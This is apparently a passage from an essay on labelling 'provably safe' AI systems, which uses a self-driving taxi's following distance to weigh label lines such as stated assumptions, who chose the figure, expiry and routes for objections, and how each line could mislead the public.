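| Assumptions | The taxi can brake at 6 m/s², and the car ahead brakes no harder than 8 m/s² |
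| Who chose the figure, and how | The company, without consulting the town |
| What another figure would allow | 83 metres would still work with brakes at 4 m/s², but a full lane would carry about half as many cars |
| Expiry | Valid for 12 months |
| Objections | To the town's licensing office, which must reply within 30 days |

If the company shortened the gap from 83 metres to 42 and kept the label "provably safe", the version number would still change from 2 to 3. Most passengers would not notice or care. A journalist might, but not if the company issued a new version every week, as is common with software, because the important change would be hard to find among trivial ones. The town could require a separate number that changes only when a figure affecting the public does.

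Stating the assumptions would have helped VIPER's customers, who learned too late how much of the proof was missing. But a list of assumptions can turn into a disclaimer. If a car with worn brakes hit the car ahead, the company could argue that it had warned everyone, although the other driver never agreed to the assumptions. The list would also omit any assumptions the engineers didn't think of, and a reader might take it as complete.

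Naming the person or body that chose the figure addresses the worry about legitimacy most directly, because it corrects the impression that the figure came from mathematics. But that line on the label could also mislead. "Set after public consultation" could refer to a meeting that four people attended. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes Democracy Levels, a framework for assessing how democratically an organisation makes decisions about AI. Putting a level on the label would be more informative than "consultation", but an independent body would have to award it, and people would have to trust that body.

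Showing what a different figure would allow helps people disagree with the chosen one. But if the company picks the comparison, it can influence their opinion. A following distance of 42 metres looks sensible next to 139 metres, which allows for a car ahead that stops instantly, and generous next to 20. A regulator could set the same comparisons for every company. Its choice would also influence opinion, but critics could challenge it once instead of company by company.

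Dalrymple and colleagues have already proposed a form of expiry date, in which a system is deployed for a limited time and must then pass verification again or move to a safe mode. This protects people against an outdated world model, as long as somebody updates the model. It does much less for value choices, because if nothing else has changed, the company can run the proof checker overnight and renew the certificate without anyone reconsidering the 42 metres. To make the council reconsider the figure, the expiry date would have to apply to its approval, so that it had to vote again. Annual votes would take time and make it harder for companies to plan, and councillors might come to approve renewals without debate. Longer periods would be reasonable, with an early review after a serious accident.

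Objections are easy to ignore even when there is a printed route for sending them. TRUSTe's users sent in thousands of complaints that led to no required changes. Konrad and colleagues would measure how long replies take and how the cases end, which would expose an office that rejects everything. But a fair office might also reject most objections for good reasons, so people would learn more from its published reasons than from the share of objections that succeed. The taxis would also need to show the address for objections on the outside, since passengers are not the only people at risk.

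The most serious objection to all six lines is that people won't read them. Many refrigerator buyers ignored running costs even though the label listed them in dollars. A longer label may make things worse. In the experiments with MyJob, a fictional recruitment system, a label listing seven principles raised people's belief in the system's competence more than a simple label did. People might take the six lines as proof of openness and ask even fewer questions, which would again divert scrutiny.

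The town could put the full table on a website for journalists, councillors and campaigners, and one sentence on the taxi, such as "Keeps at least 42 metres at 108 km/h, a distance chosen by the company". That sentence leaves out the assumptions and the alternatives, but it is short enough to read at a crossing and doesn't use the word "safe". A company might refuse to print it if its competitors could still write "provably safe", so the town would probably have to require it of every company.
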